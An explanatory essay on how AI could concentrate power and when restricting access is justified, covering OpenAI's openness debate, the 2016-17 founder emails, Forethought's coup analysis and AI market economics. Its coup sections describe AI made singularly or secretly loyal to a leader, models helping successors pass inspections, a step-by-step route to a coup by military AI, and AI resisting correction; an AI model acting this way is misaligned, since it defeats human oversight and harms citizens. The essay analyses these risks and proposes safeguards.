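# How AI could concentrate power, and which scenarios justify restricting access to it

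## How the question arose: OpenAI's plan to give AI to everyone

Power concentration means that a single actor or small group gains enough economic, political or military power to impose its will on everyone else. AI could bring this about because capable systems may do the work for which rulers, generals and company heads have always needed other people's cooperation. Giving everyone the technology would keep anyone from ruling by being the only one to have it, but it would also give it to the most reckless and hostile people. One of them might use it to attack others or might release uncontrolled AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend and which they cannot correct or stop. The alternative is restricting access, which means that a developer or government limits who may use, download or learn how to build an AI system. Restrictions matter most for frontier models, the most capable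 AI models in existence at a given time, and they leave only a few people or organizations in control of those models.

Only some concentrations of power are catastrophic. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets three conditions for the extreme case. AI must enable an actor to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. A firm that earns monopoly profits from AI might meet only the first condition.

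The current debate over whether to spread or restrict AI largely took shape in December 2015, when a group of Silicon Valley investors and researchers founded OpenAI with the stated aim of making AI widely available.

### The case for many AIs

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from donors. It would encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and it would share any patents with the world. The founders wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". That is the wording on OpenAI's site now, but a copy of the press release posted the same day has "as is possible safely" instead. The copy, Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), was posted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working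 on large-scale risks from technology. It isn't clear which wording came first. In the version with "safely", the founders already accepted that safety could limit how widely AI should be distributed, which is the point their critics would press.

Openness, the policy OpenAI took its name from, means publishing an AI system's research, code or weights so that others can use and build on them. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. A model has open weights if its developer has published them, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. In 2015, discussions of openness were mostly about code and research findings.

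Musk and Altman explained the policy to the journalist Steven Levy. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the central exchange at length in *Should AI Be Open?*, a reply he published on his blog Slate Star Codex six days after OpenAI's announcement. Musk told Levy that there were two schools of thought, one wanting many AIs and one wanting a small number, and that many was probably good. Altman wanted AI that was free to everyone instead of "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human", and he named Google as the sort of company that might otherwise keep it to itself. Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering a Dr. Evil who used its work. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He said that if there were only one dominant AI, and it went wrong or Dr. Evil got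 hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

The reasoning behind the plan was that most people mean well, so most AIs would serve people who mean well. The AIs would all draw on the same published work, so they would be about equally strong. A bad actor with one of them would therefore be outnumbered, whereas a sole owner of AI would face no opposition. This holds only if defending is about as easy as attacking, the AIs reach their strength at about the same time, and their owners can steer them.

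The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had done much to start the discussion, doubted most of this. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he objected that having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will serve humans. Many modern humans competed with one another, but this did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet. If developers all build on the same published code, their AIs may all contain the same flaw, and openness makes this more likely. Separate systems can also fail together in ways that none of them would alone, as simple trading algorithms did in the stock market's Flash Crash. Attack may also be cheaper than defence. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes inexpensive while protection stays costly, every additional person with the technology makes a release more likely.

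Bostrom agreed with Musk and Altman on the narrower matter of concentrated power. If more developers stay close to the frontier, a single developer is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. So the founders' claim that wide access protects against a sole owner is much better supported than their claim that it protects against bad actors.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander opened his reply with a fable about nuclear weapons. In 1920, elites foresee the atomic bomb and fear that the first nation to own one could rule the world by force. They start their own Manhattan Project and discover that bombs need uranium, which is scarce enough for one nation to control the supply. This frightens them more, so they keep their physicists working until they find a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from parts of a Model T engine. However, if the builder makes any mistake,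 the bomb explodes and destroys the hemisphere. The elites declare that they have defeated atomic monopoly and send the instructions to every household in the world, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

In the fable, one clumsy household per hemisphere is enough to cause disaster, even if nobody is wicked. Alexander uses this to shift the discussion from Dr. Evil to accidents. The comparison assumes the disputed claim that an ordinary mistake with advanced AI would be fatal to bystanders, and he spends much of the essay defending that assumption.

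Alexander first objects that Levy, Musk and Altman were all asking who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a kitchen appliance. If Dr. Evil did manage to use one, he writes, we should "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because we have no right to expect anyone to have usable control over the first such system. He then imagines a race between two other characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and destroy humanity, and is willing to test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral doesn't worry about that and wants to finish first. Since skipping the tests is faster, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had always been that the best researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good, giving him an unfair advantage.

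Openness removes that advantage. If Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles and publishes them, but waits to build anything until the safety work is complete, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and run them. Because anyone can use existing designs at full power, the pace of the whole field depends on whoever does so first, who will be, in Alexander's phrase, "the most careless person in the world".

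The more developers are able to build a dangerous system, the more likely it is that one of them will do so without safeguards, even if none is unusually reckless. Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance of going ahead without safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five developers and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is invented, and real developers watch and influence one another, but the risk would very likely still rise with the number of developers. Bostrom made the same point, and added that a close race makes it harder for careful developers to stay careful. Suppose that a method of control takes six months of work after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a two-year lead could do that work and stay ahead, but one whose rivals all have the same code would lose the lead to someone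 less careful. Any safety measure that makes an AI slower or less capable creates the same problem.

An earlier version of Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) is still on the Future of Life Institute's site. In both versions, he says he would be wrong if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, because openness would then keep anyone from gaining too much power by having the only AI. The rest of his argument is about those two conditions.

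Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, which gives rivals and governments time to respond. A rapid takeoff, which Alexander and many others also call a hard or fast takeoff, lasts weeks or months and is over before they respond. In Alexander's extreme example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

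An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, could lead to something like that, but Alexander argues mostly from biology. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, and then only tens of thousands of years passed between the spears and nuclear weapons. The birth canal may limit the size of human brains, a constraint that computers do not have. So once researchers understand the basic principles, adding hardware might be enough to make AI smarter than humans. These analogies show that a rapid takeoff is conceivable more than that it is likely. If one did happen, sharing AI widely would achieve little, because hardly any time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody could be said to "have" the AIs.

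The control problem is how to make a very capable AI do what its makers intend and accept correction. Alexander's example is Google Maps. It has a simple task, excellent engineers have worked on it for years, and tens of millions of people use it daily, yet it still occasionally directs someone over a cliff. Google then patches it. A much more capable AI with an equally perverse goal might understand that its makers had meant something else, keep the goal anyway, and act to prevent the patch. Testing a weak version wouldn't show much about a stronger one, which would have far more ways to cause trouble. The remedy, if there is one, is a long period of careful testing as the AI becomes more capable, and Dr. Good loses that period by publishing.

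### Takeoff speed and control as a two-by-two

The argument fits into a table. Alexander did not draw one, but he says what should happen in three of its four cells.

| | Control is easy | Control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Spread access. There are many AIs of similar strength, their owners can steer them, and nobody can exploit sole possession. | Restrict access, at least until methods of control catch up. *(An inference: Alexander does not discuss this case.)* |
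| **Rapid takeoff** | Restrict access. The first to finish could overpower everyone else, and published research might make that person a Dr. Evil. | Restrict access. A careless developer finishes first, and nobody can stop the resulting AI. |

Restriction also seems right in the cell for slow takeoff with hard control, but the case for it is weaker than anywhere in the bottom row, and it would weaken further as control improved. The point about the most careless person still applies, because a developer can skip the safety work in a slow takeoff as well as in a rapid one, and published designs help such a developer. But in a slow takeoff, early failures happen to weaker systems, when there is still time to notice and react. Outsiders with access can also help find the faults, and Bostrom favoured partial openness so that they could contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its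 plans.

The two dimensions are also not independent, because a rapid takeoff leaves less time for testing, which makes control harder. A rapid takeoff with easy control would therefore be rather odd. The first system would have to be obedient more or less by luck, or its makers would have to have solved the control problem beforehand. This combination still matters a good deal, because it is the only one in which the fear of a human tyrant is itself a reason to restrict access.

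Restriction is the better choice in three of the four cells, but that doesn't settle the matter unless we know how likely each cell is. In the earlier wording, Alexander says he thinks we live in the world where AI passes very quickly from below human ability to far above it, and where it is very difficult to control without preparation. In the later version, on Slate Star Codex, he replaces that sentence with a question about what happens if we don't live in a world where progress is slow and control is easy. The later version is easier to defend but weaker as an argument, because a reader who thinks slow progress and easy control are likely can agree with every step and still side with OpenAI.

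Alexander then goes through the futures that OpenAI's founders might have been trying to prevent. He complains that he cannot tell which one they had in mind, and there are five:

- One company dominates an AI that nearly every computer user comes to need, which he compares to the position of Microsoft Windows and regards as something the world got through.
- AI makes the rich richer and the poor poorer, which strikes him as an odd worry about software that anyone can copy almost for free.
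- AI progresses very quickly and gives somebody a ridiculous amount of power, in which case he expects the government to break up the company or regulate it.
- Somebody armed with AI becomes stronger than the government, which he thinks could happen only if the AI grew too fast for the government to notice, and that would be a rapid takeoff, where publishing research makes matters worse.
- A large corporation secretly builds an AI more powerful than the US government, which he finds somewhat scary but far less bad than extinction.

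Alexander concludes that none of these dangers is serious enough to justify the loss of safety that comes with openness. The first is easy to misread in the later version, which mentions only an AI "dominated by one company". The earlier version asks the reader to suppose that AIs progress slowly, are easy to control and remain dominated by one company while almost every computer user comes to depend on them. This is the top-left cell, where he has already said that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense. So even in the case that most favors the founders' approach, he thinks the danger is too small to justify giving up much safety.

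Throughout, he judges the outcomes by how bad they would be, comparing a world with a corporate ruler to a world with no people in it. He hardly considers how likely each outcome is, and he estimates neither probability. If uncontrolled AI were very unlikely and a permanent dictatorship quite likely, his conclusion could be reversed.

### The emails of January 2016

Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders within about two weeks. On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's competing AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was no panacea for safety and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to the essay for the more obvious arguments and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the full exchange, which came out among the documents in Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

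OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, sent Musk a summary of the essay. He took it to describe a hard takeoff in a world where safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that world, publishing everything would help any unscrupulous person with enormous computing power build unsafe AI. This is the scenario in the bottom-right cell of the table, except that Sutskever made access to hardware a condition of the danger, while Alexander had mentioned a supercomputer only in passing. Under that condition, most people who downloaded the code would be unable to do much with it.

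He accepted the conclusion anyway. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", copying Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer. According to the timestamps, this was less than an hour after Hassabis's message.

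Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Under Sutskever's interpretation, people would instead get the use of AI, or its benefits, while OpenAI kept the knowledge of how to build it. This greatly reduces the risk from a careless developer, since customers cannot strip the safeguards from a model that runs on someone else's computers. But it is a much weaker protection against concentrated power. A company that lets hundreds of millions of people use its AI can also cut off their access, and only the company has the version without limits.

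It is hard to say how much the essay contributed to OpenAI's later secrecy. One short email and a one-word answer show little more than that the founders had read the argument and agreed with it. They soon had a commercial reason for secrecy as well. According to OpenAI (2024), they realised in early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, would take billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. Musk had given it less than $45 million and other donors a little over $90 million. OpenAI published the Sutskever email while defending itself against Musk, so it had good reason to present the move to secrecy as something the founders had agreed on long before.

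Musk had sued OpenAI, claiming it had betrayed its founding promise. His complaint called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Metz and Ghaffary, *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans*, 2024). No court has decided whether the promise was binding. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on that basis (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

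Both sides have since softened their positions somewhat. Asked on Reddit about releasing weights, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", though not everyone at the company agreed (quoted in Willison 2025). Alexander wrote in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that his objection had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak.

### Which way the fear of concentration points

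The emails also show that OpenAI's founders feared a concentration of power. Hassabis, who was urging OpenAI to publish less, ran the laboratory they most wanted to counterbalance. In a September 2017 message listed by Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever reminded Musk of his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Hassabis's arguments for publishing less may have been good, but a leading laboratory gains when its challengers stop sharing with each other. The same fear then arose within OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, which gives one side of a bitter quarrel, Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and the others refused because they thought it was against the mission for any individual to have absolute control.

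Usually the fear of concentration is an argument for wider access. If one company holds the leading AI and takeoff is slow, every additional holder of a comparable system reduces that company's leverage, because customers, rivals and governments have an alternative. The argument applies to politics as well as markets. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power using AI in place of the human supporters a coup normally needs. This does not require a takeoff, because a gap in access could also open instantly. Stead and Hobbs list hacking, hidden loyalties built into AI systems and outright seizure of control as ways this could happen. Leaving the strongest systems with a few people makes such a coup easier, though spreading them would not by itself make the systems already inside an army more trustworthy.

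If takeoff is rapid and AI is controllable, the same fear is a reason to narrow access. The first developer to finish might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all its rivals together. Publishing the research would then let more people compete to become that developer, but the losers would still have no share in the result. Alexander concedes that in this case we do have to worry about Dr. Evil, and concludes that we shouldn't be giving him our research.

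Bostrom found a related effect that doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions. Suppose that computing power is already plentiful and a single final insight sets off the intelligence explosion. Openness then makes it more likely that a small group captures the future. If every group works in secret, each has to make all the discoveries itself, so a large group's advantage grows faster than its size. If everyone publishes, each group needs only to add the last piece, and its chance of winning is roughly proportional to its size. For illustration, suppose the odds under secrecy are proportional to the square of the headcount. A team of 10 competing against a team of 1,000 then has odds of 1 to 10,000 under secrecy and 1 to 100 under openness. If hardware is the bottleneck instead, equal access to algorithms favours whoever owns the most computers, and Bostrom expected this to tie influence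 more closely to existing wealth and political power.

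## One owner controls the leading AI while progress is slow

In this scenario, AI improves over years and does what its owner intends, and one person or company owns the best systems. Alexander thought this danger tolerable because he expected a government to stop any owner who was becoming too powerful.

### The argument that a government will act in time

Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that a government will probably take action if it notices someone getting "a quarter as powerful as it is". An owner of AI could then win only by overtaking the US military before officials had time to respond. The quarter is a guess, but how long officials have depends on how fast the owner's strength grows. Going from a quarter of a government's strength to all of it takes two doublings. If the government's strength stays the same, officials have two years to break up the company or regulate it when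 the owner's strength doubles every year, but only two weeks when it doubles every week.

Secrecy could also defeat the argument, since a government can't respond to progress it hasn't noticed. Alexander wasn't very alarmed by this, and asked whether Larry Page of Google would be a worse ruler than some existing rulers. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain in a slow takeoff, because a company would have to hide its progress for years and any employee could reveal it.

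Alexander's historical example is the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States destroyed two cities with them but then mostly failed to press its advantage, and the Soviet Union stole the designs. So the sole owner of a decisive weapon doesn't always use it to rule everyone else. However, this is a single case, and the owner was a democracy whose president needed many people to build, deliver and authorise the bombs.

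Coup plotters usually use part of the state's own forces and keep the rest from intervening, but the argument compares the owner's strength with the government's as if the two were separate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, studies how AI could make such coups easier. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some plotters have needed only a few battalions. That is much less than a quarter of a state's strength, and those battalions count towards the government's strength until the day of the coup.

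### Why rulers have needed people who can refuse

A dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to patrol the streets, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and all of them can refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd. Officials can delay an order, interpret it narrowly or tell a journalist, and workers can strike. Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through a society regardless of its constitution. Established democracies rarely experience even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and have little reason to join a plot that they expect other soldiers to refuse.

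The check gets stronger as a plot needs more people. Suppose each person the plotter needs has an independent 10% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. With five people, the chance that nobody does so is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With fifty, it is about 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, and real conspirators choose their accomplices carefully, but the risk of exposure is why plotters try to keep the group small. A small group, however, has usually not been enough to run a country.

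AI could replace the fifty, but it would have to be far more capable than the systems of 2025. Forethought has in mind AI that beats the best human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. A thousand robots running copies of one model would most likely all refuse an order or all obey it. This would make an army of well-designed robots harder to corrupt than a human army, since a plotter couldn't look for the few units willing to join. But whether the robots refused would depend on how the developer trained the model and whose orders it follows.

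After a coup, people would still have little power to resist by refusing to cooperate. Strikes and civil disobedience have little effect if AI can do the strikers' work. A new ruler could even replace the people who helped in the coup with AI, and would then not need to keep generals and ministers content. Forethought thinks such a ruler might stay in power indefinitely.

Some of this could happen without robot soldiers. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law selectively against opponents or watch far more people. If AI replaced the staff of an electoral commission, the commission could no longer check a leader who controlled the AI. Forethought also compares AI to oil. Governments that rely on resource revenue instead of taxing their citizens tend to become less accountable, and relying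 on taxes from AI companies might have the same effect.

### AI made loyal to an institution's leaders

Forethought's first risk factor is singular loyalty, where an institution's AI workforce obeys one person or a small group. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical norms as well as instructions, especially in armies and governments, where many people will be watching. But it worries that leaders will secure this loyalty anyway, and gives three short scenarios to show how.

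In the first scenario, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want further ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore carry out harmful instructions if they are legal. These could include building a hidden loyalty into the next model, which may not be illegal yet.

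In the second, an army buys AI-controlled robots during tensions with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order.

The third is more openly political. A popular president announces that AI will replace staff throughout the executive branch and must put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. Newspapers object and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure from him.

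These leaders can demand obedient AI without planning a coup. Executives want AI that does as it is told because it is more productive, and a president may be tired of officials who obstruct him. The opportunity to seize power can come later, perhaps to a successor. It is also hard to specify what the AI should do instead of always obeying. Armies have so far designed their AI to follow instructions and left human operators responsible for whether those instructions are lawful. To guard against a coup, an autonomous system would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insists that his order is legal. Many people would reasonably be reluctant to give a weapon that much discretion.

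Singular loyalty requires neither speed nor secrecy, the two exceptions in Alexander's argument. Newspapers have reported the president's plan, and it could take years to carry out, but the president leads the government that was supposed to notice and respond.

### Hidden loyalties that survive inspection

AI has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the law or its users while secretly serving someone else. Forethought worries most about company heads planting such loyalties, though officials or foreign governments might also do so. Once AI systems do most of a company's research and obey its head, he could tell them to make the next generation loyal to him, and no other person would need to know. Each generation would pass the loyalty to the one it designed, until some of these systems were running a government's weapons.

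There is some experimental evidence that a planted trait can be hard to remove. Forethought cites *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the deception could persist through safety training. This makes hidden loyalties more than speculation, but it doesn't show that an AI could pass a loyalty through several generations of models, or recognise the moment for a coup months after an army had inspected it.

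If one developer is far ahead, an inspection could fail because outsiders don't understand its systems well enough to find what it has hidden. The army may have to rely on that developer to check its own work. AI systems already loyal to the company's head might also help a new model pass its tests. By the time an army examines a product, the company's internal systems may have been loyal to its head for years.

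A slow takeoff weakens the hidden-loyalty route more than it weakens singular loyalty. Rivals and auditors have longer to catch up with the leader's techniques, and they can look for the loyalty again in each new generation of models. The plotter also has to keep the secret for longer. A hidden loyalty could still work without a rapid takeoff if somebody has enough access to plant it, inspectors miss it, and customers put the AI in charge of something important.

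### One route from beginning to end

The route to a coup described by Forethought that best fits slow progress begins with what Forethought calls a flawed command structure in military AI. This account can be combined with the earlier robot army scenario.

1. Two countries are military rivals, and each fears that the other will automate its forces first. One of them starts to replace soldiers with autonomous drones and robots.
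2. The head of state argues that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to command them. This is a reasonable demand, since nobody wants an army that ignores the elected government.
3. The developers train the systems to obey both him and the law. They test for many kinds of failure, but they don't settle what should happen if he gives an illegal order and says that it is legal. A crisis abroad makes further delay look more dangerous than an imperfect system.
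4. Over the following years the army deploys more of these systems. It still has many human soldiers, but there are now enough machines to do the work of the few battalions that past coups have needed.
5. The head of state comes into conflict with the legislature. With the help of an AI adviser, he prepares a legal justification for emergency measures, worded so that the military systems will accept it.
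6. He orders them to take control of the capital. In a human army some officers would hesitate, ring each other up or refuse. The machines comply, and the human units elsewhere face the choice of fighting them or accepting what looks like a finished matter. Coups often succeed by creating that impression.
7. Afterwards he replaces the officials and workers who resist, and eventually the allies he no longer needs.

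Only the last order has to happen quickly. Forethought expects AI to greatly accelerate weapons research, which is one reason it thinks armies will hurry. But an ordinary arms race could also make them hurry, so the route would still work even if ten years passed between the first robot and the coup. Alexander's warning threshold also never applies, because on paper the plotter has commanded the whole army from the start, rather than growing from a quarter of the government's strength to all of it. Until now, commanders have not had complete control of their armies because soldiers could refuse orders.

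Alexander's argument is stronger when the owner is private. To seize power, a company with the best AI but no army would have to plant hidden loyalties in the state's systems, hack them, or build its own weapons. Building an armed force is slow and visible as long as it takes many people, and a government would normally shut it down. So if progress is slow, the head of a government is probably a greater danger than the head of an AI company, unless the company supplies the government's AI and nobody else can check it.

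### OpenAI's quarrel over control in 2017

The quarrel between Musk and OpenAI's other founders over a planned for-profit company raised a similar problem. OpenAI (2024) published messages from the negotiations. In one, Shivon Zilis, the go-between, reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60% of the equity.

In one of them, from mid-September 2017, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors, with Sutskever, Brockman and Altman holding the other three seats at first. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. With sixteen directors he would have about a quarter of the influence, and he thought he should probably lose if everyone else was truly against him. But adding a director would require the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so two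 of Musk's four appointees could have blocked any newcomer and kept his majority from shrinking.

Brockman and Sutskever objected a week later in an email to Musk and Altman, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but his conduct in the negotiations had made them doubt it. They also argued that, whatever his intentions, it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to, since they could choose one that ruled out a dictator.

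Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter much more than any individual. The argument about human refusal applies to companies too. A researcher's threat to resign restrains the owner only while he needs the researcher, so it would restrain him very little if AI could do the research.

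In 2017 the threat still worked. Musk replied nine minutes after the email that he'd had enough, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. He never got the control he had asked for, and he resigned as co-chair the following February. But Brockman and Sutskever, who had helped found OpenAI partly to prevent an AI dictatorship, admitted that they had almost let him take control. They had been afraid to raise their concerns with a powerful colleague, and the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had distracted them from the issue. They credited Altman with standing his ground, though they also asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals.

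In May 2026, the court dismissed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because he had filed it too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that he would appeal. OpenAI had restructured in 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A non-profit foundation controls it, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026). An independent board is one of the checks Forethought wants, but it only works if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive.

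### Objections and replies

Armies are cautious about new weapons, especially ones that might turn on their own side. Forethought agrees, but expects competition to erode this caution. It also points out that some coups have needed few troops, so the danger begins long before an army is fully automated. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the plotter has enough machines in the right place and that human units stay out. An army that kept people in charge of the capital's garrison would be much harder to take over, even if it had many drones at sea.

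Another objection is that institutions would have time to adapt. If AI takes a decade to go from today's abilities to those of a complete army, legislators and judges have a decade to write rules for it. This is the best reason for optimism about a slow takeoff, and Forethought partly agrees, since it thinks countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if people start on them now. But the extra time helps only if the legislature stays independent enough to use it, and a leader can spend the same decade weakening it. Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power usually do so gradually, by replacing officials and winning court cases, a process political scientists call backsliding.

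Even good rules might not last, because a leader who wants power could repeal them first. Forethought gives several reasons they might survive. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. A leader would also find it harder to justify removing rules that barely reduce productivity. And many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years preparing for it. I don't see how to test that last claim against past coups, since AI has never made one easy.

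If the army bought its AI from several companies, the suppliers could also check one another. One company's hidden loyalty would affect only part of the force, and the other companies' systems could watch for it. This works well against hidden loyalties as long as the suppliers are really independent. If they all used the same leading model to design their products, one flaw or loyalty could still end up in all of them. Having several suppliers does much less against singular loyalty, because a president who demands obedient robots from every company may get them unless at least some of the companies refuse.

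### The remedies, and whom they restrict

Forethought would begin with rules on how people may use AI. Developers can put these rules in their contracts with governments and in a model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. The most important rules are that AI should obey the law and refuse to help anyone stage a coup or plant a hidden loyalty. For military AI, Forethought adds that no single person should be able to command enough of it to seize power. An army could give each junior officer a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to persuade the officers. Or it could let the machines act as one force but require several people to approve orders to it, and let a court veto unlawful ones. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, and fitting them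 with an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

It is hard to build an AI that obeys the law, because somebody has to decide what the law means when the two sides of a constitutional crisis disagree. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those people gain a great deal of hidden power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Human courts can't do that, since soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed to run the country. If the AI interprets the text for itself, people have an incentive to look for loopholes. Forethought doesn't have a full solution, but its firmest advice is to test the rules against an enormous number of strange and controversial cases before relying on them.

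Rules about behaviour don't help if a model only appears to follow them, so Forethought also wants audits for hidden loyalties. The auditors, ideally independent, would need the model's internals, its training data and preferably the training code, with a record of who changed what. Inside the company, different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Staff could take a digital fingerprint of each model after training and check later that nobody had altered it. Unlike most corporate security, these measures have to work against the chief executive as well as thieves and foreign spies.

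The state would buy its military AI from several independent suppliers and merge the leading developers into one national project only if other dangers made that necessary. A single project might be safer in some ways, since it could protect its models better and wouldn't have to race domestic rivals. But nobody outside it would have comparable skill to inspect it, and a fault in its AI could affect every system the government and army used.

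| Remedy | Who loses freedom of action | Effect on public access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI refuses illegal orders and requests to plant loyalties | Heads of state, commanders, executives, and any user with the same aims | Almost none |
| Several people share command of military AI | Heads of state and senior officers | None |
| Audits, code review and internal security | Executives and engineers | None for people who use the model as a service |
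| The state buys from several suppliers | Officials and a dominant supplier | None, and it helps more developers survive |
| Developers share strategic and persuasive abilities widely | Anyone hoping to keep them to himself | Wider |
| Developers withhold weapons abilities and give hacking abilities to defenders first | The public, as well as any single insider | Narrower |

Most of the restrictions apply to insiders, the people who already control the AI or the army. Only the last row clearly keeps something from the public, and it does so because terrorists or foreign enemies might misuse the technology. To prevent a coup, Forethought would ideally make every ability public. Where that is too dangerous, it wants auditors, several parts of government, and both the executive and the legislature to have access or at least oversight, so that no one person has exclusive access to abilities that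 could enable a coup.

Internal security could conflict with wider access if the developer published the model's weights. Forethought wants to stop insiders from obtaining a version of the model without safeguards, and anyone with the weights could make one. Offering access through a service avoids this problem. When a single owner leads and progress is slow, the fear of concentrated power is therefore a reason to constrain the owner and give other people comparable AI, but it does not by itself justify keeping AI from the public.

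## One firm monopolises the market for AI

A company could become the only owner of leading AI by outselling its rivals until they could no longer afford to compete. It would not need to deceive an army or take over a government. Alexander compared this danger to the dominance of Microsoft Windows, but the comparison is reassuring only if an AI monopoly would be as easy to escape. It is also unclear whether any firm will monopolise AI.

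### Why the largest firm can undercut the others

The usual argument for expecting a monopoly begins with costs, which *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines in detail. A developer pays for training before it has any customers, and training costs the same however many it later gets. Answering each customer's requests then costs comparatively little.

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and serving each customer costs another $50. A firm with 100 million customers has to recover $100 of the training cost from each of them, so it breaks even at a price of $150. A rival with an equally good model but only 10 million customers has to recover $1,000 from each, so it breaks even at $1,050. If the larger firm charges $200, it makes a profit of $5 billion, while the rival would lose $850 on every customer at that price.

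The same arithmetic limits how many firms can survive. If customers together pay $50 billion more than it costs to serve them, and each developer spends $10 billion on training, at most five developers can recover their costs. If the cost of training then triples while that margin only doubles, at most three can. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled every year, and they don't know whether revenue will keep up.

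The market for AI so far seems to be growing fast enough to support more than one developer. Businesses were spending on AI at a rate of $177 billion a year by September 2026, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in the AI developer Anthropic. Yue (2026), in *Global Enterprise AI Spending Reaches $176.8 Billion*, a Chinese-language article about the report, gives $33 billion for 2025. The report estimates that businesses spend $1.70 on using AI for every dollar that goes into developing models. That $1.70 isn't profit, because developers and software companies still have to pay to run the models.

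Feedback from users could also favour the leader. More customers produce more data about what works, which improves the product and attracts more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop mathematically. Several firms can coexist if use improves the product only weakly relative to how quickly the accumulated data loses its value, but past a certain threshold the market tips towards one firm. The paper argues that AI is crossing this threshold, because developers now rely more on human feedback and data generated by AI models, and less on public text that anyone could collect.

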